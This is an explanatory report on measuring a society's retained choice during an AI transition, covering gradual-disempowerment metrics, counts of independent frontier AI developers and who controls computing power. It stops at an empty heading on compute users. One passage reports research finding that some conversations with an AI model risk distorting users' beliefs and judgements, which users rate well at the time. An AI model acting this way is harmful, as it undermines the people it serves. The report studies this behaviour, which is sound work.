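# Empirical indicators of retained choice during an AI transition

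## What retained choice means and what an indicator of it must do

Retained choice is the range of significantly different futures that a society can still bring about, and its ability to choose among them and reverse course. It may shrink during an AI transition, the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over a growing share of the work and decisions that people used to handle. Companies, ministries and households can each hand over a few tasks and decisions for good reasons, and together lose much of their influence over their society's direction, without any vote, law or disaster marking the change. Nobody can observe that loss directly, so researchers have proposed indirect measures, such as the number of firms able to build the most capable AI models, or how well people work without AI.

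### Options, choosing and reversing

Suppose a town sells its only water plant to a private company on a thirty-year contract. Before the sale, the council could lower the tariff, change the treatment or drill a second well. How much of that choice survives depends partly on which options the contract leaves open, since it may forbid a second well. It also depends on whether the council can choose among those options. The council may keep the right to approve the tariff every year but employ nobody who can understand the company's cost figures. Finally, it depends on whether the town could take the plant back, which requires a buy-back clause, money and people who know how to run the plant. Just after the sale, the clause is useful because the old engineers still live in town. Fifteen years later they have retired and the clause is of very little use, though the council never decided to give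 up the option.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a similar structure by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It also requires being able to re-set goals along the way. On this account, control over machines is secondary to whether people can get what they want. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. They add that control has levels, so people can lose it over a small matter without losing it over a large one, and that it always belongs to a particular person or group. The sale of the plant may weaken the council and strengthen the company's owners, which a single figure for "the town" would hide.

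Reversibility should be assessed separately from dependence, because the danger is dependence that people cannot reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive: they have lost meaningful influence, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. A low score for human agency reflects only the situation at the time of assessment, not whether people could regain influence later. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) address the second condition in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research institute RAND. They advise organisations to monitor who makes up the coalitions that settle decisions, and to benchmark their "reversibility capacity", meaning whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. This capacity requires expertise, institutional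 knowledge and working forums for deliberation.

### Indicators, proxies and construct validity

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to track something they cannot observe directly. A proxy is an indicator that stands in for the thing of interest and can change independently of it. Construct validity is how well an indicator measures what its makers or users say it measures.

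The number of licensed plant operators on the town's payroll, for instance, is a proxy for the town's ability to take the plant back. It correctly falls when operators retire. But it also falls if the government tightens the licensing rules, although the town has lost no skill. And it does not change if the company installs control software that none of the operators has ever used, which makes the plant harder for the town to take back.

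Published indices have the same gaps, and the better ones document them. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries' AI governance, limits the index to whether governance measures exist and what characteristics they have, and excludes whether they work. A country could therefore gain credit for a framework that nobody enforces. The methodology doesn't support reading the ranking as a measure of which governments can steer AI.

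Measuring the options people have is also different from measuring their power to use them, and even the options are hard to measure. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), by the economists Pattanaik and Xu, shows why. It ranks menus by the freedom they offer, starting from three modest axioms. All menus with a single option offer equal freedom. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, never changes their order. The only ranking that satisfies all three orders menus by their number of options. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle naive. Under it, a town choosing among five water companies with the same parent owner has more freedom than a town choosing between a company and a public utility. Later attempts to account for how different the options are have run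 into impossibility results. The word "significantly" in the definition of retained choice therefore requires a judgement that no formula supplies, and anyone who counts AI developers has to make it too.

Development agencies have more practice at measuring power. GSDRC's *Measuring empowerment in practice* summarises a World Bank framework that separates people's assets, such as skills and information, from the opportunity structure, meaning the rules and institutions around them. The framework grades empowerment by whether a choice exists, whether people use it and whether using it gets them what they wanted. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes how these grades can diverge when people keep their power in principle but lose it in practice, merely because letting a central actor handle things is convenient. The National Academy of Public Administration's *The human agency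 paradox* proposes asking whether citizens feel they have meaningful control and whether they can appeal effectively when things go wrong, which a count of available services does not measure.

### Where the demand for indicators came from

Most of the present interest goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well in part because they needed people's labour and thinking. As AI replaces both, explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken, and so does the implicit pressure that comes from being needed. Ordinary statistics would miss this process. An economy, for example, could look healthy on all the traditional measures while human influence over it fell. The paper therefore proposes metrics for each of the three systems. The same team also presented the argument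 at a machine-learning conference, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

| System | Metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make; the scale of AI spending without human supervision; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
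| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI mostly creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture passes from one person to another |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security forces; how far traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

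These metrics are suggestions for a research programme, and some are much easier to measure than others. Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, but nobody publishes the fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes, and analysts could disagree about what counts as one decision. Only the last political metric directly measures whether people still get their way. Most of the others measure how much AI does, and *Gradual disempowerment* leaves open how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. One reader commented that the dynamics in the paper are more likely to concentrate power in a few humans, or in misaligned AIs, than to disempower everybody. Several of the proposed metrics would look about the same in either case.

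Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's authors, later published a list of open tasks, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). It calls for a "representative portfolio of indicators", with some way to account for things that are important but hard to measure. Douglas called this the project he most wished he could do himself, though he was making no effort to do it. In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, another author, told Rob Wiblin about an initiative for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, meant to track how much agency people are losing.

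The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* carries out part of the programme. It shows metrics on the economy, culture and society alongside recent news. It aims to track AI's influence over important social functions, which is related to retained choice but different from it, because AI's influence can grow in a hospital where doctors can still overrule it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a larger tracker in June, covering labour markets, economic growth and technology adoption. The *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* instead collects events, such as Albania naming an AI system as a government minister. Events are easier to understand than indices, but a list of them has no denominator, and a longer list one month may only mean that its compilers searched harder.

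### Adoption and disempowerment

The main objection to such efforts, made in the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that many proposed metrics do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. This is correct as far as it goes. If everyone has AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will be pleased with the result. Metrics can also miss disempowerment. National adoption figures would barely change if a single ministry followed an AI system's advice on whom to detain.

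Formal measures of power do not settle what retained choice means. They roughly measure how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals from its current position. The post's counterexample is a remote control to the universe with unlabelled buttons, whose holder has every option but almost no power because they don't know what each button does.

The post also suggests checking whether people can still predict what a system will do, whether they report feeling disempowered, and whether they rubber-stamp its decisions. A tester can check for rubber-stamping by planting cases that a reviewer ought to flag. One reply to the post points out that planted cases catch the failures a tester expects, but miss cases where reviewers notice a problem and keep quiet for fear of liability.

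A more awkward weakness of self-report is that a satisfaction survey taken straight after a conversation could show higher satisfaction where users have retained less choice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "situational disempowerment", its term for exchanges that risk leaving users with distorted beliefs, judgements that are not really theirs, or actions at odds with their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for this, but *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the same research, adds that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is rising. Users tend to rate such conversations favourably at the time, and poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

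Adoption and retained choice should be measured separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for AI research, proposing metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects, including whether human oversight keeps pace. In the water town, the share of operating hours under automatic control means little without the time staff would need to restore supply by hand. Adoption data are still worth collecting because they show where to check whether choice has been retained.

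### Whether societies push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead criticizes the story behind the indicators, arguing that gradual scenarios assume AI will spread smoothly against weak opposition without showing why opposition would stay weak. On Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Industrial history also contains many examples of feedback that counteracts change. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects the transition to branch, with reversals, and to follow different paths in the United States, the European Union and China.

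The two sides are closer than this sounds. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it. They disagree mainly about whether people's capacity to push back survives the transition, and repeated measurement can provide evidence on that. If Jedlička is right, a series on delegation to AI should change direction after strikes, elections and new laws, and should diverge between countries. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, backlash should still occur but should move the series less each time. Indicators are therefore useful even to someone who fully accepts the critique, though not for predicting a date by extending the recent trend in a straight line.

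Every indicator also needs a stated baseline, preferably an early one. The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the models assume institutions and public reasoning are healthy at the start. It cites the international survey of adult skills, in which the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Most of that period came before the first popular chatbots. A skills series that began in 2024 would miss this earlier decline, and readers would be tempted to blame AI entirely for any decline that followed.

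### Four questions for every candidate

These difficulties reduce to four questions that a builder or a critic can put to any proposed indicator:

1. What loss of retained choice would move it?
2. What else would move it?
3. How soon would a loss show?
4. Who could manipulate it?

An indicator must name a specific loss, whether of options, of the ability to choose, or of the ability to reverse, in order to answer the adoption objection. Because an indicator is a proxy, its users must also ask what else could move the figure, and the literacy example shows what happens when nobody asks. Timing matters too, since a warning is most useful while reversal is still possible. A perfectly valid measure that registers the loss of the last engineer a decade late only records what has already happened. Manipulation becomes a problem as soon as anybody acts on the numbers. Goodhart's law says that a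 measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and Douglas points out a further problem here, which is that governments are among the intended users and may themselves have incentives to reduce human influence. Jedlička adds that indices can help to create the reality they describe, even if nobody cheats.

Data are now available for one of the cultural metrics, so the questions can be tried on it. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* used a model that detects linguistic patterns typical of AI on a large sample of web pages, and found significant signs of AI authorship in 9% of them as of June 2026. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports the figure from the same research as 9.6% with older pages included, and 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

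This figure is a reasonably good measure of how AI text is spreading but a weak measure of retained choice. A loss of human influence over culture would change it, but the link is loose, because pages that nobody reads count as much as popular ones and a person may have directed every sentence of an AI-written page. Other things also change the figure, including detector errors. The detector flagged around 1% of pages before ChatGPT, when there was hardly any AI text to find, so its false alarm rate is roughly 1%. The overall share also lags far behind the share among new pages because it includes years of older writing. Publishers can lower the figure, too, by rewriting AI text until the detector no longer flags it.

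Five other candidates have enough data or method behind them to go through the same questions one at a time, before anyone considers merging them into a composite index:

- The number of independent frontier developers, organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, stands for how many separate sources of the technology a society could turn to.
- The concentration of compute, the computing capacity that AI models need for training and use, reflects how few owners could set terms for everybody else.
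- Indices of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions whatever those decisions are, and of democracy bear on whether a society can settle on a course and follow it.
- The share of delegated decisions, those whose content an AI system settles whether or not a person formally approves them, tracks how much of the choosing people still do.
- Unassisted tests, which measure how well people or organisations perform a task without AI, come closest to the ability to reverse.

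## Counting independent frontier developers

If one frontier developer raises its prices, changes its terms or fails, its customers can switch to the others. To count independent developers, an analyst has to set a cut-off for "frontier", list the organisations that pass it, and check whether each could carry on without the others. Most published figures don't include the independence check. The count depends largely on the cut-off, and the evidence for 2026 supports anything from two developers to 47.

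### How the OECD gets both 47 and 8

The widest count, from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, puts the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks, such as reasoning and coding, at 47 in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only 8 reach what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, up from 2 three years earlier.

According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, researchers build the underlying database by collecting each model's list price from cloud providers' public websites and matching it to published benchmark results. They count the firm that made a model as its developer, regardless of whose cloud sells it. Models don't have to meet a minimum level of ability, so the 47 developers can include any firm with a language model on the market, and the rise from 9 is weak evidence of how many firms can build the best ones. The database excludes models that developers keep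 off the market and may miss some Chinese models because of access restrictions.

To draw the frontier, the OECD gives each model a price and a quality score. The price assumes that three-quarters of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) go in and one quarter comes out:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × r

The factor r adjusts for reasoning models, whose providers charge for intermediate text that the user never sees. A model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a combined price of $4 if r is 1. If it generates three hidden tokens for every visible one, r should be 4, and the combined price rises to $11.50. The OECD's note inverts the ratio, defining it as visible tokens over all tokens, which would understate the price of models that reason heavily. Anyone reproducing the figures would need to check which definition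 the database uses. The quality score is a weighted average of results on school-level, graduate-level and novel tasks, plus a measure of which answers users prefer.

A model is on the frontier in a given month if no other model offers at least the same quality for less. Suppose four models score 40, 55, 60 and 80 and cost $1, $4, $3 and $12. The $4 model drops out because the $3 model is both better and cheaper. The $1 model stays, even though it scores half as high as the best. A firm can therefore reach this frontier with a cheap, modest model, while a firm whose model is nearly as good as the best can miss it if the price is too high. The 8 firms each offer the best quality at some price, but some of them may be far from able to train the most capable models.

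That choice is sensible for a study of markets. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), who devised the measure, point out in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that many users don't need the best model and would rather pay a tenth as much for one that is good enough. At that time, five or six developers alternated at the frontier, with around ten close behind, and cheaper or better models replaced 30% of those on it every month. With that much turnover, the count can stay the same from one month to the next even though the firms have changed, so whoever publishes it should also name the firms.

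### Counting by benchmark lead

A stricter cut-off is based on capability alone, and some authors apply it simply by naming the leaders. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service. Neither source gives a threshold, so anyone repeating the count a year later couldn't be sure of counting the same thing.

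A benchmark can supply a threshold for counting frontier developers, though the threshold is not steady. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, a score of 55 on its index of general capability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted on 23 October that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Counting every developer within five points of the leader would have given at least four that day.

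Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index with different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The same rule now produced a count of two developers, although none of the four models had changed.

The new version may well be better. Private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of it, so developers have less chance to train on the questions. But gaps in points aren't comparable between versions. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, handles a similar problem by setting the best result of each benchmark era to 100 and scoring other models relative to it. That puts the eras on a common scale, but the scores still depend just as much on the choice of tests. Kimi fell from 95% of the leader's score to 79% between the two versions of the index.

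Release dates also affect the count. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google returned to the top three on 30 September with its first large proprietary model in over seven months, which scored 12 points higher than its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. A five-point rule would have excluded Google one day and included it the next, though its ability to train frontier models clearly hadn't changed overnight. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) records Google in first place four weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows that it was third by 18 November, even though its new model was slightly better than the previous one.

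Which developer leads depends on the test, even on a single day. Of the nine tests in the October index, Anthropic's models led four and OpenAI's two, while Moonshot, Google and Meta each led one. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked that Anthropic model first, with 65 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in the same month, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. A count of leaders can show whether one company has pulled away from the others, but it changes too easily to be useful for anything else.

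### Counting by lag

The alternative is to count any developer whose best model is no more than a set number of months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each one, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis scale built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

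The count can change with the dates used to measure lag. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. Under a 91-day limit, Moonshot would have passed on 1 December and failed on 2 December with no new release from anyone. Moonshot had also sold access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. A count of suppliers should use the 52-day figure, because customers could already buy the model, while a count of models that no supplier can take away should use the 64-day figure.

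The research group Epoch AI publishes other estimates. Its index covers general capability, and its *Leading AI companies* includes a cybersecurity result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can handle. The post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from the private ones.

| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag of the best open-weight models |
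|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

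Mozilla's figure relates a lag in months to a gap in ability. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the models behind them can. If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a larger gap.

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most for the count. Developers can practise on public questions, deliberately or not, so followers may look closer to the frontier than they are. Results from Amazon (2026) are consistent with this. Amazon's new model, Ergo, scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a widely used coding benchmark, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's own held-out software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. The two tests contain different work, so practice need not explain the whole reversal, but Amazon had little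 reason to invent a test on which its own model loses by 20 points. Under a six-month limit, the best open-weight developers would be counted on most of the public evidence but not on the private evidence.

The right cut-off depends on the purpose. A school that plans lessons with AI loses little by using a model that is several months old, but a ministry that has to defend its networks against attackers who use the newest models may find a six-month lag in cybersecurity unacceptable. The count should therefore be published at several lags, such as zero, three, six and twelve months, using the same private tests, so that readers can pick the lag that fits their case.

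### Testing each developer for independence

The developers on a list may not all be independent of one another. Two of them might share an owner, depend on one another for equipment, learn from one another's models or make the same mistakes. Each of these needs a separate check, because a developer can be independent in one respect but not in another.

**Ownership and control.** The analyst asks whether one person or board could decide for both companies, through a majority stake, board seats or contract terms such as a veto. A purchase can also reduce choice without changing the number of model developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe how SpaceX, which had already acquired the developer xAI, signalled in spring 2026 that it would probably buy Cursor, a coding tool whose users can pick among many companies' models. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which now has a reason to favour its owner's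 models. Companies can also split or merge to change the count, a problem that the section on gaming covers.

A developer that trains and runs its models in a rival's data centres can continue only as long as the rival keeps renting to it. The analyst needs to know what share of the developer's compute comes from companies with competing models, when the contracts end and how long a move would take. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers rent or use, but contract terms are harder to find. This conflict of interest is common among suppliers. Amazon and Google both sell cloud computing and release their own models, and Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, also appears on Artificial Analysis's chart of model developers.

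A shortage of compute can quickly limit a developer's ability to serve customers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that in July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, which would let other organisations host the model. This protects users from Moonshot's shortages but doesn't give the company more compute to train its next model.

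Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer that relies heavily on it may own all its equipment and still depend on a rival, because its progress would slow if the rival closed access. Benchmark scores don't measure this dependence, because a model gets the same score whether or not its abilities came from distillation.

A developer whose model leads on a test has probably added something of its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the nine tests in October, but this is weak evidence of independence, because a model could also take the lead by learning from several rivals and then improving with practice. Stronger evidence would come if the leading companies stopped offering their newest models to outsiders. Developers that rely on distillation should then stall near the level of the last public model, while the others keep improving.

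Separate companies can build models that fail on the same questions, perhaps because they train on much the same text. Suppose two models each get 20% of a test wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail on the same question 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both fail on 12% of the questions instead, a hospital that uses the second model to check the first catches only 40% of the first model's mistakes, rather than the 80% it would catch if the mistakes were unrelated.

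By a standard statistical formula, n models with an average correlation ρ between their errors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so three models count as 1.5 independent ones and eight count as about 1.8. The total stays below 2 however many models are added. The numbers are invented, but they show that going from three developers to eight may add very little for people who want a second opinion.

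Some questions are hard for every model and some answer keys are wrong, so even unrelated models will share errors. Comparing models only on questions of similar difficulty removes part of this problem. Checking whether the models chose the same wrong answer also helps. On a question with four options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance, if the wrong options were equally likely to be chosen.

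A plain count of developers ignores how alike they are, the same problem Pattanaik and Xu found with counting options on a menu. The formula accounts for similarity only in the errors developers' models make on one set of questions. It doesn't measure whether five companies would all refuse the same request or all obey the same government, so an analyst has to examine those separately.

### When a supplier cuts off a customer

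The existence of several independent suppliers doesn't guarantee supply to any particular customer. In mid-2025, as Ramzanali and Wheeler recount, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a popular AI coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was moving closer to a rival. Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code.

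Windsurf's customers could have switched to other developers' models at the time. But a product built around one model isn't easy to rebuild around another, and its users may have chosen it for that model. Competition also gave Anthropic its reason for restricting Windsurf's access to its models, since a company without competitors would not have cared who bought Windsurf. Having more suppliers can therefore give customers more alternatives, but it can also mean that a customer who gets close to one supplier loses access to more of the others.

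Ramzanali and Wheeler want a rule against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, like the older rules for railways and telephone companies. The case suggests adding a switching test to the count of developers. Someone would replace the main model in a real product with another developer's and record how long the work takes and how much performance drops. Five developers are five real options if switching takes a week, but the count is of little use to a customer who has just lost access if switching takes a year.

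### Models that stay inside the company

Every figure so far is based on models that outsiders can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had already used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. People in and around the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

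Raschka's 93-day gap is probably a minimum because, as Raschka acknowledges, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model at that level two months before it released one, Moonshot was about five months behind.

If the leading developers stopped releasing their best models, the public frontier would stand still, and more developers would catch up and pass the cut-off. The count would rise even as outsiders' access to the strongest AI fell, so anyone relying on the count alone would wrongly conclude that the situation had improved.

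Developers also release some models only to selected users. Gemini 4 Carbon was the top model on the index while Google limited it to such a group. The OECD brief cites Anthropic's release of its Mythos models to a chosen group of companies, for cybersecurity reasons, as a case in which early partners can gain an undue advantage over their competitors. A careful count would record the best model each developer offers as downloadable weights, as a public service and to selected partners. Counting internal models would require confidential reports to an auditor or a government tester, giving at least the date on which each model passed a given level. Until someone collects those dates, the count will cover only the models that developers offer to others and may miss more advanced ones they keep internal.

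### Whether more developers is better

The case for wanting many independent developers is the usual case for competition. Users who dislike a company's prices or rules can leave, and a government can refuse a supplier's terms when it has another supplier to turn to. The OECD finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the lead kept changing hands. Küsters and Kullas warned in 2024 about the risks to competition in AI. Their *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026) finds model development notably more competitive than they expected, though they still regard computing power, which the next indicator covers, as the main bottleneck. Open weights strengthen the case, since a developer can't take back a model that its customers have already downloaded.

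Rivals may make it harder for a company to slow down. Some insiders in Mills's report think companies should stop training new models, and some employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. Anthropic told Mills that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI's chief executive praised a proposal for industry-wide limits. This doesn't prove that competition prevents restraint, but a company that could easily slow down alone would have less need for an industry-wide limit.

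If each developer independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to a pause, three developers would all agree about half the time and eight about one time in six. Real companies watch each other, so one company's pause may make the next more likely. A national law can bind all the developers within its reach at once, but the OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from two countries, the United States and China.

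The lag between a leader and a follower is also roughly how long the leader could stop before the follower caught up. A follower three months behind gives users a nearly equivalent alternative but leaves the leader only about three months to stop. A follower two years behind is a poor alternative but leaves the leader plenty of time for caution. If followers depend on distillation, the leader could stop for longer, since they would slow down too.

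Having only one frontier developer would not be ideal. It could stop without fear of being overtaken, but outsiders could not easily make it stop, and its customers would have no alternative if it continued. The number of developers is a fairly good measure of options but a poor measure of the ability to reverse course. An increase is good for buyers but may make a pause harder to arrange, so a set of indicators should not automatically count it as an improvement.

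### The count on 3 December 2026

The list below includes only public models and makes no deduction for dependence. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon easily pass the six-month test because both score above the best model available to the public at the end of October.

| Definition | Developers that pass | Count |
|---|---|---|
| First place in November on at least one of two broad benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis index and GDPx | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
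| Best public model no more than 183 days behind the proprietary frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon | At least 5 |
| Any developer on Artificial Analysis's November comparison chart, plus Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December | The five above and Alibaba, DeepSeek, InclusionAI, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Reflection, SpaceX, Tencent, Thinking Machines, Xiaomi, Z.ai | 17 |

The middle row is marked "at least" because Raschka dates only open-weight followers. Developers whose best models are closed, most obviously Meta and SpaceX, would need the same calculation. Amazon passes by six days and would drop out of the count on 10 December unless it released a better model.

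Deductions for dependence should appear beside the total, with the reason for each, so that readers can see whether the count fell because a company left the frontier or signed a new contract with a rival. Location should have its own column, because all five companies in the middle row are American or Chinese. A government that wanted a supplier from neither country would have to use the widest list, which includes the French company Mistral.

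## Measuring who controls computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies included in the strictest count of developers, own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Whether they control their compute depends on the definition of "control", which an analyst has to choose before measuring how concentrated that control is.

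### Five kinds of control

At least five parties have some control over Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX owns it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of the newer Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

| Kind of control | Who has it at Colossus 1 | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the chips | SpaceX | Sell them or choose the next tenant |
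| Renting them | Anthropic | Decide what runs on them until the contract ends |
| Supplying them | Nvidia and the makers of its parts | Refuse to deliver more |
| Hosting them | Tennessee and the United States | Inspect, tax or seize the site |
| Legally switching them off | Any authority that can order SpaceX to stop serving a customer | Cut off a user without touching the machines |

Owners and users are easy to confuse, even in a careful dataset. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centres has a column for each, but it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 next to dates in 2024, well before Anthropic rented the site. A history of users built from that column would credit Anthropic with machines that a competitor was using at the time.

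Sales figures and satellite images don't show who has legal control of computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that US export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud computers outside China, with some restrictions. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions a rule on remote access that the US Commerce Department issued in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes how Washington moved that month to block the chips that Chinese companies rented just outside China. The chips' lawful users could change while their owner, supplier and location stayed the same.

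A legal power to restrict chips isn't always effective. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. For comparison, OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's datasets don't measure legal control over computing power. An indicator of legal control would have to list, for each large user, which authorities could lawfully stop its supply, how much notice they would have to give and whether the user could appeal.

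### Estimating who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports to work out how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. Epoch AI then attributes these chips to buyers, using similar evidence about large purchases.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

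Outsiders don't know exactly how many chips Nvidia sold or what share each buyer took. Epoch estimates each owner's holdings with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws plausible values for these unknowns at random and calculates the resulting holdings. Epoch reports the median result as its main estimate and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles to give a 90% range.

The estimated ranges for two owners' computing power can overlap even when it is clear which of them owns more. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 16 million H100e, of which company A bought 20% and company B bought 16%. A then has between 2.0 and 3.2 million, and B has between 1.6 and 2.56 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more than B whatever the total is.

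Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total.

Epoch published these shares in April 2026, and the releases listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* up to late November include no newer estimate. The shares may have changed considerably since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips, equal to about 40% of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of those chips may belong to Anthropic, which planned to buy many TPUs in 2026.

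Epoch also defines ownership loosely. A data centre it attributes to one company may partly belong to outside investors or serve as collateral for a loan. A company in financial trouble could therefore lose control of compute that the dataset counts as its own.

### Estimating who uses them

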